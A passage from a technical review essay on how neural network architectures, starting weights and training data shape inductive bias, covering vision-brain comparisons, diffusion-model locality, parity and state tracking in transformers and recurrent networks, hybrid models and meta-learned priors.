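Convolution alone does not guarantee a good start, since ConvNeXt is convolutional and starts poorly. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ConvNeXt and the transformers with different recipes from the other models, which may partly explain why these two families improved slowly but cannot explain the differences before training.

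Sufficiently complex random convolutional networks predict neural responses well in early visual areas but not in late ones, according to an abstract on Lifeboat's web page *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted*. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) similarly found that, during training, networks came to resemble the early sensory areas first, and the late and prefrontal areas only after far more training data.

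A random network can match brain activity better if its architecture is chosen for that purpose. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for such convolutional designs. Even with random weights, some of the resulting networks matched brain activity better than pre-trained classifiers did. But because the search used brain data to select the designs, they had in effect been fitted to the brain.

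Similar brain scores are weak evidence that trained networks have learned the same abstractions. Conwell and colleagues found that many networks with clearly different representations scored equally well, and suspect that the usual methods of comparison are too flexible. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced each network to fewer than ten dimensions, the ones it shares most with other networks, and its similarity to the brain changed little. Two networks could therefore have similar scores because they share a few dimensions, even if they differ in everything else.

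Gokce and Schrimpf's fitted curve for brain activity levels off at 0.48, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable score. Their curve for behaviour, which compares the mistakes networks and primates make in recognising objects, has no such limit. By these curves, increasing the training compute from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the score for brain activity from 0.39 to 0.42 and the score for behaviour from 0.30 to 0.39. The different architectures agree with one another, but all of them still miss about half of what could be predicted about brain activity.

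### Monkeys, children and adults

Behavioural tests can probe more abstract distinctions than those between object categories. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares over 200 pre-trained networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, on three tasks. In each task, the viewer sees a sample and picks the picture that matches it. From least to most abstract, the tasks concern similarity of meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between objects.

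On more abstract tasks, both the networks' and the monkeys' choices differed more from those of human adults. The networks' internal representations still shared some structure with all the human groups. Similarly, AlexNet's representation contained more information about shape than its answers showed.

How closely a network matched people depended on its architecture, size and training, including whether it was trained on language. Ready-made networks usually differ in several of these ways at once, so the comparison isolates the effect of architecture less well than a controlled experiment would. It does suggest that agreement on photographs of everyday objects may not extend to relations.

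Experiments with newborn animals address how much built-in structure a learner needs. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* simulates the view of a chick raised in a plain white room with a single object, which it sees from a range of only 60 degrees. A general-purpose network with no built-in knowledge of objects or space learned features that identified the object even when the view changed. The succession of views apparently supplied enough information to learn this abstraction.

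### Where diffusion models get their locality

Image generators allow a more precise test of what an architecture contributes, because researchers can derive the ideal solution to their training problem mathematically. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images by minimizing the average squared error between the cleaned image and the original. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

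Suppose the training images are x₁, x₂ and so on, and y is one of them with added noise of standard deviation σ in each pixel. The denoiser with the lowest possible error on the training set returns a weighted average of the training images,

D(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

As the noise shrinks, almost all the weight goes to the nearest training image, so a perfectly trained model would end up generating a copy of it. Real models produce new images, so something must keep them from learning this solution.

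Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to the locality and shift equivariance of convolutional networks. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on the patch of the input around it. They worked out the best denoiser that has both properties, which uses the same weighted average, but separately for each pixel. It compares the patch around the pixel with every patch of the same size in the training set, wherever that patch lies, and averages the central pixels of the patches that match best.

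A ring of four pixels shows how this produces new images. Suppose the training set contains only 0000 and 1111, and each patch is three pixels wide. When hardly any noise remains, each patch is closest to whichever of 000 and 111 agrees with most of its pixels, so each pixel takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. This rule leaves six images unchanged: the two training images and four new ones, 0011 and its three shifts. The unrestricted denoiser can end only at the two training images.

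A local denoiser can produce more images if it is also equivariant, meaning that it applies the same rule at every position. If 0001 were the only training image, a local denoiser with separate rules for each position could produce only 0001, while an equivariant one could also produce 0010, 0100 and 1000.

On photographs, the restricted denoiser builds a mosaic from patches of different training images. This would explain why image generators sometimes draw hands with too many fingers, since each finger looks right locally but nothing constrains the total number. The theory predicts the individual outputs of trained convolutional models with a median r² above 0.9 on several datasets of small images. For a model that also has attention layers, the median r² is lower, at about 0.77 on CIFAR-10.

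The patch size is a weak point in the explanation based on architecture. Kamb and Ganguli chose it separately for each noise level to fit the trained network, rather than deriving it from the network's design. A deep convolutional network can combine information from a much larger area than its individual filters cover, so its design does not force it to use small patches.

Lukoianov and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, derive locality without any network architecture. They start from the best linear denoiser. If the images have an average of zero and the matrix C holds the variances and covariances of their pixels, this denoiser multiplies the noisy image by

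W = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of W lists how much one output pixel depends on each input pixel. Two pixels with variance 1 are enough to see how it works.

| Correlation between the pixels | Noise variance σ² | Weight on the pixel's own noisy value | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

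The other pixel helps when it is correlated with the first and the noise is strong. The formula doesn't include the distance between pixels, but nearby pixels in photographs have the strongest correlations, so the best linear denoiser depends mainly on nearby pixels without being restricted to them. The region it uses also shrinks as the noise falls, a pattern that Kamb and Ganguli had to fit. Lukoianov and colleagues replaced the square patches with regions calculated from the data, and the resulting formula matched a trained network better than the earlier theory did.

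Both explanations predict locality for ordinary photographs, but they make different predictions for images in which distant pixels vary together. If the architecture causes the locality, a convolutional network trained on such images should still use mainly nearby pixels, whereas if the data cause it, the network should start to use the distant ones. Lukoianov and colleagues altered a training set to create such distant correlations, and the trained network's sensitivity spread to the pixels involved. This is strong evidence that the small patches come from the data.

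Pixel statistics still do not explain why the models create new images, because the denoiser that copies training images has access to the same statistics and has a lower training error. Something other than the data must lead networks to a solution closer to the local one, perhaps their limited capacity, their bias towards smooth functions or the optimiser. The experiment also does not settle the role of equivariance. The dispute has reduced how much of the explanation can be attributed to architecture, but has not ruled out its contribution.

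### Multi-resolution classifiers

Classifiers that label ordinary photographs as people do can label altered ones very differently. An adversarial change is a small alteration to an image, chosen using the network's gradients, that makes the network misclassify it. For a standard network, the change usually looks like faint noise to a person, which suggests that the network's category "apple" includes patterns unrelated to apples.

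Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to prevent this by giving a classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions and combining predictions from several of its layers. The classifier withstood standard attacks unusually well, and the changes that did fool it often made sense to people. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes two of them. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. The essay infers that networks can learn human-like visual abstractions from internet images if the architecture imposes some consistency across scales.

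Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that much of the method's apparent robustness was an artefact of the tests. The classifier's random noise and its way of combining predictions hid the gradients that standard attacks need. With attacks adapted to this, accuracy fell from 48 per cent to below 15 per cent on CIFAR-100, and from 62 per cent to below 15 per cent on CIFAR-10. These attacks changed each pixel value by at most about 3 per cent of its range.

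Following this classifier's gradients often changes a picture in ways that people can interpret, so some of the features it relies on resemble those that people use. However, the boundaries between its categories are not human-like, because changes too small to alter what a person sees still change most of its answers.

The method is also weak evidence about architecture, because the classifier was mostly a standard ResNet and only the input encoding and the rule for combining predictions were new. A perceptron or a vision transformer with the same multi-resolution input might produce equally meaningful pictures.

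## What do transformers and recurrent networks find easy or hard to learn?

An architecture can keep a network from learning a function either because no setting of the weights computes it, just as a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, or because training almost never finds the settings that do. Both obstacles are easier to study in sequence models than in image classifiers, because transformers and recurrent networks store the past so differently. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and looks them up by attention, so its memory grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network or state-space model has only a fixed-size state.

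### Copying from a fixed-size memory

Suppose a recurrent network reads four bits and must then write them out again. If its state holds three bits, it has eight possible values, but there are 16 strings. Whenever two strings lead to the same state, the network writes the same output after both, so it can copy at most eight of the 16 correctly. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the general version. If the state has S possible values and the input is a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of size D, the network's error rate is at least

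1 − S/D^L.

The proof relies only on counting states, so it needs no unproven assumption. It holds regardless of how many weights the network has or how long each update takes.

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string by lookup. To write the next token, it takes the last n tokens it wrote, finds them in the original string, and writes the token that follows them there. The method can fail only if the same n tokens occur twice. In a random string of 300 letters with n = 5, the chance of this is below 300²/26⁵, or 0.8 per cent. Trained transformers seem to do something similar. When the experimenters planted a repeated sequence in the string, accuracy dropped only when the repeat was five or more tokens long.

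In practice, fixed-state networks fail long before their memory is full. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers with about 160 million weights learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters with a hundredth of the examples that the best fixed-state network needed. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba, a widely used state-space model, failed on strings only slightly longer. The accuracy of transformers declined gradually with length, and one with position codes suited to the look-up method was almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

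Part of the difficulty is having to store tokens before it is clear which ones will be needed. In another task, the network had to find a short key in a string and return the tokens next to it. Mamba did poorly on long strings when the key came after the string, but perfectly when the key came first, because it could then ignore everything that did not match.

The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting that text. But the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion, at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries.

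### Keeping track of changes

A fixed-size state should help a network track a small situation through many changes. Suppose a ball lies under the first of five cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups. The order of the swaps matters, because swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves the ball in third place, while the reverse order leaves it in second. An ordinary recurrent network with one layer can track any number of swaps by updating its state after each one.

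Common state-space models probably cannot track five cups through every sequence of swaps, according to Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024). *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* shows that circuits in the class TC⁰ can simulate the state-space models Mamba and the earlier S4, as others had already shown for transformers. These circuits have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and their number of gates grows only as a power of its length. Tracking the cups means composing permutations of five objects, which is one of the hardest problems in a second class, NC¹, whose circuits may deepen in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no network that TC⁰ circuits can simulate can track the cups through every sequence of swaps.

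This conclusion holds if the network has a fixed number of layers, its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision, under the same conjecture. A network could still succeed on sequences up to some fixed length.

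The limit comes from the matrices that update the state. S4 uses the same matrix at every step. Mamba's matrices vary with the input but are diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied separately. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but the result of a series of swaps depends on their order.

Merrill and colleagues also trained networks to multiply sequences of elements from three groups, each with 60 elements, and recorded how many layers they needed for 90 per cent accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length tested, as did a modified S4 whose full, non-diagonal matrix depends on the input. For the two groups in which order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. TC⁰ circuits can compute the products for one of these two groups, so the theorem does not explain why the architectures needed more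 layers for it. Either these architectures can compute less than TC⁰ allows, or training does not find the solution.

A small change to the matrices can remove the limit. DeltaNet, another recurrent network with a linear update, multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one and β normally lies between zero and one. Take k = (1, −1)/√2 and let the state (1, 0) mean that a ball is under the left of two cups. With β = 1, the update gives (½, ½), so the ball's position is lost. With β = 2, the update swaps the two entries and gives (0, 1), so the ball is now under the right cup. Allowing β to go up to 2 lets the matrix have negative eigenvalues, so it can reverse some vectors instead of only shrinking them.

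Grazzi, Siems and colleagues prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) that a linear recurrent network needs a negative or complex eigenvalue to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Their theorem assumes finite precision, a fixed number of layers and strings of unlimited length, but no conjecture about circuits. A single number h is enough to track parity if each 1 changes h to 1 − h, which multiplies h by −1 and adds 1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. If the multiplier cannot be negative, a long run of 1s drives h steadily towards a limit or infinity, until rounding makes odd and even counts indistinguishable.

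Allowing negative multipliers raised a linear recurrent network's accuracy on parity from chance to perfect. The network was trained on strings of up to 40 bits and tested on strings of up to 256. Grazzi and colleagues also trained language models with up to 1.3 billion weights and found that the change did not harm the models' predictions of ordinary text.

### Parity in a transformer

Parity extends exclusive-or to any number of bits: it is odd if the number of ones is odd, and even otherwise. Ordinary recurrent networks learn it easily and apply it correctly to longer strings, but transformers have persistent trouble with it. Suppose an attention layer averages over 100 bits, of which 50 are ones. Flipping a zero moves the average from 0.50 to 0.51 and changes the correct answer from even to odd. Flipping another zero moves the average to 0.52 and changes the answer back. With n bits,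 each flip moves the average by 1/n, so later layers have to magnify smaller differences as the string gets longer.

Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer with layer normalisation can, in principle, compute parity at every input length. Layer normalisation helps because it rescales activity to a fixed variance, which can greatly magnify a tiny difference. However, Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn this solution through training.

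Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use average sensitivity to explain why some functions are hard for transformers to learn. A function's average sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all input strings of a given length.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 5 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
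| Is the number of ones odd? | 5 | 101 |
| Are most bits ones? | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Is the first bit a one? | 1 | 1 |

They prove that a transformer computing a very sensitive function must be fragile. Shift all its weights slightly in a random direction and measure the mean squared change in its output. If the answers are −1 and 1, then for long enough inputs this change is at least about

(average sensitivity)/n,

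however small the shift, apart from a term that vanishes quickly as the network gets wider. For parity the ratio is 1, which is the error of a network that ignores its input and always outputs zero. For the majority function, the ratio falls towards zero as n grows, so the theorem predicts no fragility.

The weight settings that compute parity on long strings are therefore isolated points, surrounded by settings that compute something much less sensitive. This helps explain why training seldom finds them, and why a network that has learned parity on short strings fails on long ones, where a slight deviation from the exact solution is enough to ruin it. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that fragility rose steadily with length for parity but hardly at all for the other functions. The theorem does not assume limited precision, but it does assume very long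 inputs and a transformer in which every position can attend to every other. In most language models, positions attend only to earlier ones. The theorem also describes only the weight settings around a solution and does not prove that gradient descent will miss it.

Transformers can learn parity easily if they write down intermediate steps. The transformer writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. For 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new value depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the sensitivity of a step stays the same however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found little fragility in such networks even at lengths of about 300. However, the number of steps grows with the input. The TC⁰ limit also concerns answers computed in a single pass, so it does not apply to a language model that reasons in writing before it answers.

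### Linear and hierarchical grammar

Most of what a language model has to learn is far less sensitive than parity, and several rules often fit the same examples. In a well-known English example, "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?", which fits both the linear rule "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and the hierarchical rule "move the main clause's auxiliary to the front". The two rules produce different questions from "The dog that can swim will bark". The hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

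McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, trained networks on examples that fit both a hierarchical rule, based on grammatical structure, and a linear rule, based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Which rule the recurrent networks learned depended on details of their design. Only networks whose connections followed the sentence's grammatical tree consistently favoured the hierarchical rule. This suggested that a hierarchical bias has to come from the architecture.

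Later work with transformers weakened that conclusion. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) varied the training objective. Transformers trained only to produce the question from the statement often failed to adopt the hierarchical rule, but those trained to predict every word, including those in the statement, adopted it consistently. A transformer has no grammatical tree built in, so its preference for hierarchy must come from something else, and here it depended on the training objective. One possible reason is that predicting the statement also requires the network to learn how statements are built, which a hierarchical grammar describes more briefly than a non-hierarchical one.

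### Impossible languages

A related dispute is whether language models can tell possible languages from impossible ones, meaning languages that people could not acquire. Noam Chomsky and colleagues argued in 2023 that the models cannot. To test this, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained transformers on English and on altered versions of it, such as English with its words shuffled, and found that the models learned real English faster than the altered versions.

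Critics read the same results differently. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that only two of the altered languages were clearly harder to learn than English, and several others were almost as easy. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that the ranking of the languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary because no linguistic theory supports it. Hunter (2025) objects that the experiments cannot show a preference for hierarchy because they never compare an impossible language with one whose rules depend on constituents, the nested phrases of a sentence.

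Shuffling the words of each sentence into a new random order makes a language harder for any learner, because it adds randomness that nobody can predict. Reversing every sentence neither adds nor removes information, so an ideal learner would eventually predict reversed English as well as English. Any remaining gap on reversed text therefore reflects the network or its training. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports such a gap for a small GPT-2, with a final loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.81 on reversed text and 1.63 on text with a negation rule based on parity. But these results come from only one training run per language, so the gaps could partly reflect chance differences between runs.

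Tests beyond English have not supported the claim that language models generally learn human languages more easily than impossible ones. *Anything Goes?* (2025) trained models on languages from several families and found some human-like biases, but the models did not consistently learn the real languages better. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also concludes that language models do not distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. The evidence therefore suggests that models learn some kinds of order more easily than others, and that this bias only partly matches the limits of human languages. To trace the bias to attention, researchers would have to train recurrent networks on the same altered texts.

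### Hybrids and what persists with scale

Attention is good at looking things up and suitable recurrent layers are good at tracking changes, so several developers now combine them. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most closely matched large comparison between a hybrid and a transformer. They took Olmo 3, a transformer language model with seven billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with a version of DeltaNet that allows negative eigenvalues.

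They first trained small networks on short programs. One task was to follow variables through a series of swaps, another was to look up one bit in a long list, and a third combined the two, so that the swaps determined which bit to look up.

| Network | Swaps | Look-up | Combined task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | falls quickly with length | near perfect | falls with length |
| Linear recurrent network | near perfect | 68% with 128 bits | falls with length |
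| Hybrid | near perfect | perfect | near perfect |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36% with 128 swaps | perfect | 57% with 128 swaps |

Guessing would give 20 per cent on the first task and 50 per cent on the others. Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid can solve the combined task at every length, while a transformer or a recurrent network alone cannot. The proof for the transformer again assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but the proof for the recurrent network relies only on the limited size of its state.

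On ordinary text, the differences are smaller. The large hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web pages with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. On a test with very long inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. The two models also differed slightly in size and training settings.

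A more tightly controlled series, with about 60 million to one billion weights and identical data, shows how the advantage changes with scale. Merrill and colleagues fitted the loss as

E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They found no reliable difference in the exponents. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. To make the data term B/D^β equally small, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens. As with the symmetric transformer of Brehmer and colleagues, the gain is a better constant, not a better exponent. At 10²² operations, the hybrid's predicted loss is lower by 0.042, but the interval for this difference runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher, so the prediction does not establish an advantage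 at that scale.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared the same two seven-billion-weight models token by token to find the source of the hybrid's advantage. The hybrid gave the correct next token about 3.9 per cent more probability when it was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and 2.4 per cent more when it was a function word, such as "of" or "the". Its advantage almost vanished where the text repeated an earlier phrase. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets.

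Purely recurrent language models are still weak at copying at the largest sizes in these comparisons. Jelassi and colleagues found this weakness at 2.8 billion weights, and Li and Merrill later found it at about one billion, on tokens that repeat earlier text. Hybrid models largely avoid it because they keep some attention layers.

It is less clear why recurrent layers help with ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that predicting text consists of many separate tasks and that a more expressive architecture can learn more of them. A simpler explanation may be that the recurrent layers replaced attention layers that could access only about the last 4,000 tokens, whereas a recurrent state can carry information from any earlier point. Comparing the hybrid with a transformer whose layers can all access the whole text would help separate the two explanations.

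## Can a bias be moved out of the architecture into weights or data?

On the three-bit problem, a perceptron with no counting step could still learn the counting rule from reordered examples. If other biases can be moved the same way, the architecture is only one of several places to store them. Researchers have put biases into a network's starting weights and its training objective. They have also found that a network can learn some of the structure that is usually built in from its training data.

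### Meta-learning, step by step

*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* tests whether well-chosen starting weights can make up for differences in architecture. The experimenters meta-trained 430 models of four kinds: perceptrons, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what stays in the network's state.

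Meta-learning starts by drawing a task from a large collection and splitting its examples into a training set and a test set. The network takes one step of gradient descent on the training set,

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ),

where θ is the list of starting weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the training error, and α holds a separate step size for each weight. The program then measures the error of the new weights θ′ on the test set, and shifts θ and α slightly in the direction that would have made this error smaller. It discards θ′ and draws another task. After thousands of tasks, a single step from θ is enough to do well on a typical task.

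For example, suppose a model has one weight w, the correct weight a is 4 in half the tasks and 6 in the rest, and the error is (w − a)². With a step size of 0.25, one step moves w halfway to a. Starting from 0, the model reaches 2 or 3, with an average error of 6.5. Starting from 5, it reaches 4.5 or 5.5, with an error of 0.25. A step size of 0.5 would reach a exactly from any starting point. The experimenters tuned both step sizes and starting weights, so their results show the combined effect.

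### Where the architectures became alike

The first task was to learn a concept, such as "red and not striped", from a few labelled objects. Each of the 16 objects had four yes/no features, and the network received each object as bits or as a picture. With five labelled objects and random starting weights, accuracy after 200 steps ranged from 63.5 to 73.4 per cent across architectures and encodings. After meta-learning, accuracy after one step ranged from 82.3 to 85.8 per cent. The meta-learned networks may all have been close to the best accuracy that five examples allow, which does not depend on the architecture.

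The second task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. The network saw five examples of each of 20 characters and had to classify new examples of them, so guessing would give 5 per cent accuracy. All the test alphabets were new to the network.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-trained on all 30 training alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
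| Perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-learning reduced the transformer's deficit to the convolutional network from 62 points to 5, but did not reduce the LSTM's. The convolutional network also lost the least when the meta-training alphabets were all ancient. The number of alphabets does not explain the losses, because five European alphabets worked about as well as all 30, while 12 ancient ones did not.

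### Far from the meta-training tasks

In the third task, the network had to learn from noisy examples the function that gives the remainder after dividing a number by m, the modulus. One version used odd moduli up to 39 for meta-training and even moduli up to 40 for testing. The other used moduli from 1 to 20 for meta-training and 21 to 40 for testing. The table gives the mean squared error for networks that received the numbers as images and saw one noisy example for every number from 0 to 99.

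| Architecture | Even moduli, random start | Even moduli, meta-trained | Moduli 21–40, random start | Moduli 21–40, meta-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 24.8 | 0.98 | 31.1 | 53.9 |
| Convolutional network | 26.6 | 0.97 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LSTM | 10.0 | 1.30 | 49.0 | 92.2 |
| Transformer | 8.8 | 1.41 | 39.7 | 84.4 |

On even moduli, which lie between the odd ones, meta-learning almost removed the differences between architectures. On larger moduli, every meta-trained network did worse than the same architecture with random starting weights. For comparison, always predicting a function's average value would give an error of about 80 on these moduli. An LSTM trained only on moduli up to 20 kept producing curves that resembled those moduli, even though the curves clearly did not fit the examples it was given.

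The study concludes that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network must generalise far beyond its meta-training tasks. This exception matters because a built-in symmetry applies to every input, including inputs unlike any in training.

### Distilling a prior over languages

A designer can also choose the meta-training tasks to instil a particular bias. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) started from a Bayesian model, which gives each hypothesis a probability before it is given any data. The hypotheses were formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model builds rules from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating one, and gives higher probability to rules that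 need fewer operations. McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from this model and meta-trained an LSTM on them.

They then tested the LSTM on 56 languages that they had kept out of meta-training. It needed nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner that works directly with symbolic rules, while the same LSTM with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, and the meta-trained LSTM took at most two and a half minutes.

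Its speed made it possible to train the LSTM on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. Performance was measured by perplexity, where a score of 20 means the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words. Meta-training improved perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67 on the full text, but from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on 1/32 of the text. It also helped with sentences that have several levels of nested phrases, as expected from a bias that includes repetition.

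The distillation worked less well for transformers. McCoy and Griffiths think this is because transformers are worse at some of the operations used to build the languages. If so, the same bias was available to both architectures, but transformers were less able to acquire it.

### What the starting weights contain

It is disputed whether the LSTM acquired the Bayesian model's prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, whereas starting weights are a single point. A Bayesian learner also weighs its prior against the data throughout learning. The LSTM's training objective had no term for the prior, so nothing in it held the network near its starting weights.

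Well and colleagues took one of the 40 published networks, which McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 epochs, and continued training to about 55 epochs. The error on the training strings kept falling, but the error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with a large variety of strings.

The original score also covered only the 25 most frequent strings of a language, many of which appear in training. A harder test uses strings of n A's followed by n B's, where the network must count the A's to predict the end of the string. After 1,000 examples with n no larger than 16, the network had a perfect score on the frequent strings but predicted the end correctly only up to n = 38. With 100,000 examples, it did so up to n = 45. An LSTM can count exactly, so the architecture did not prevent the network from learning the rule. The symbolic learner found a rule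 that works for every n.

One reply is that stopping training early acts as a prior, because it favours functions that the network can reach in a few steps. Well and colleagues answer that the theorem behind this idea covers only a special case of linear regression, and that meta-learning does not determine when to stop. Even so, favourable starting weights are an inductive bias in the broad sense, so some bias has moved into the weights. But the evidence shows that this bias differs from the one in the Bayesian model and that long training can erode it.

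*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) gives a different account of what meta-training adds to the weights. Networks meta-trained on collections of languages organised by simplicity acquired reusable mechanisms, such as counters, but showed no preference for simple languages. Meta-training on one language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000 if that language made the network more likely to develop a useful mechanism.

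### Guidance by another network

Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, moved biases directly from one architecture to another. Their method, guidance, trains a target network to do a task while making its layers resemble those of a second network, the guide, whose weights stay fixed. The training objective is

task error + Σ (1 − CKA),

where the sum runs over matched pairs of layers. CKA (centred kernel alignment) is a similarity score for two representations. For a batch of 256 inputs, it compares how similar each pair of inputs is in the guide's layer with how similar the same pair is in the target's layer. The layers can therefore have different numbers of units.

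For images, the table below gives the share of ImageNet photographs whose correct category was among the network's top five guesses. For text, it gives perplexity, where lower is better.

| Target | Guide | Task | No guide | Untrained guide | Trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 50 layers | ResNet-18 | photographs | 1.7% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| Perceptron, 3 wide layers | ResNet-18 | photographs | 34.1% | 39.5% | 43.0% |
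| ResNet-50 without residual connections | ResNet-50 | photographs | 70.0% | 68.2% | 78.9% |
| Recurrent network | transformer | copying | 14.4% | 42.6% | 23.3% |
| Transformer | recurrent network | parity | 72.0% | 70.4% | 78.5% |
| Recurrent network | transformer | Wikipedia text | 69.2 | 59.6 | 40.0 |

A trained guide can transfer both what it learned from data and the bias of its architecture. An untrained guide has random weights, so any improvement it brings must come from its architecture and the rule for drawing those weights. The untrained ResNet-18 scored 0.24 per cent on the photographs, below the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing. But its layers still respond more similarly to some pairs of photographs than to others, and this pattern depends on its filters, pooling and connections.

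The third row of the table is evidence against the idea that matching any fixed network would help, whatever its design. The target and guide in that row differ only in their residual connections, and the untrained guide did not improve accuracy. An untrained guide did not help with parity either, so the guide's architecture was not enough on its own for that task.

The perceptrons still recognised objects poorly with guidance. The deep one reached 13.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.2 per cent for a trained ResNet-18. Subramaniam and colleagues claim only that guidance stopped the immediate overfitting that had made the network useless. The network still did not overfit when they removed the guide after 150 training steps. They infer that suitable starting weights for such a perceptron probably exist, although nobody has a method for finding them directly.

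### Filters that become local during training

A network can sometimes learn the bias from ordinary training data, without anyone having to move it there. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained fully connected networks to distinguish two classes of artificial images. At first, each hidden unit responded to the whole image. During training, many units came to respond only to a small patch, and together their patches covered the image. The resulting filters matched those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

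This happened only if the images had local structure beyond the correlations between pairs of pixels. For example, suppose that two bits are fair coin flips and a third is one exactly when the first two differ. Every pair of bits is independent, as with three separate coin flips, but only four of the eight possible strings occur. In a Gaussian distribution, the averages and pairwise correlations determine the whole distribution. Photographs are not Gaussian, partly because they contain sharp edges.

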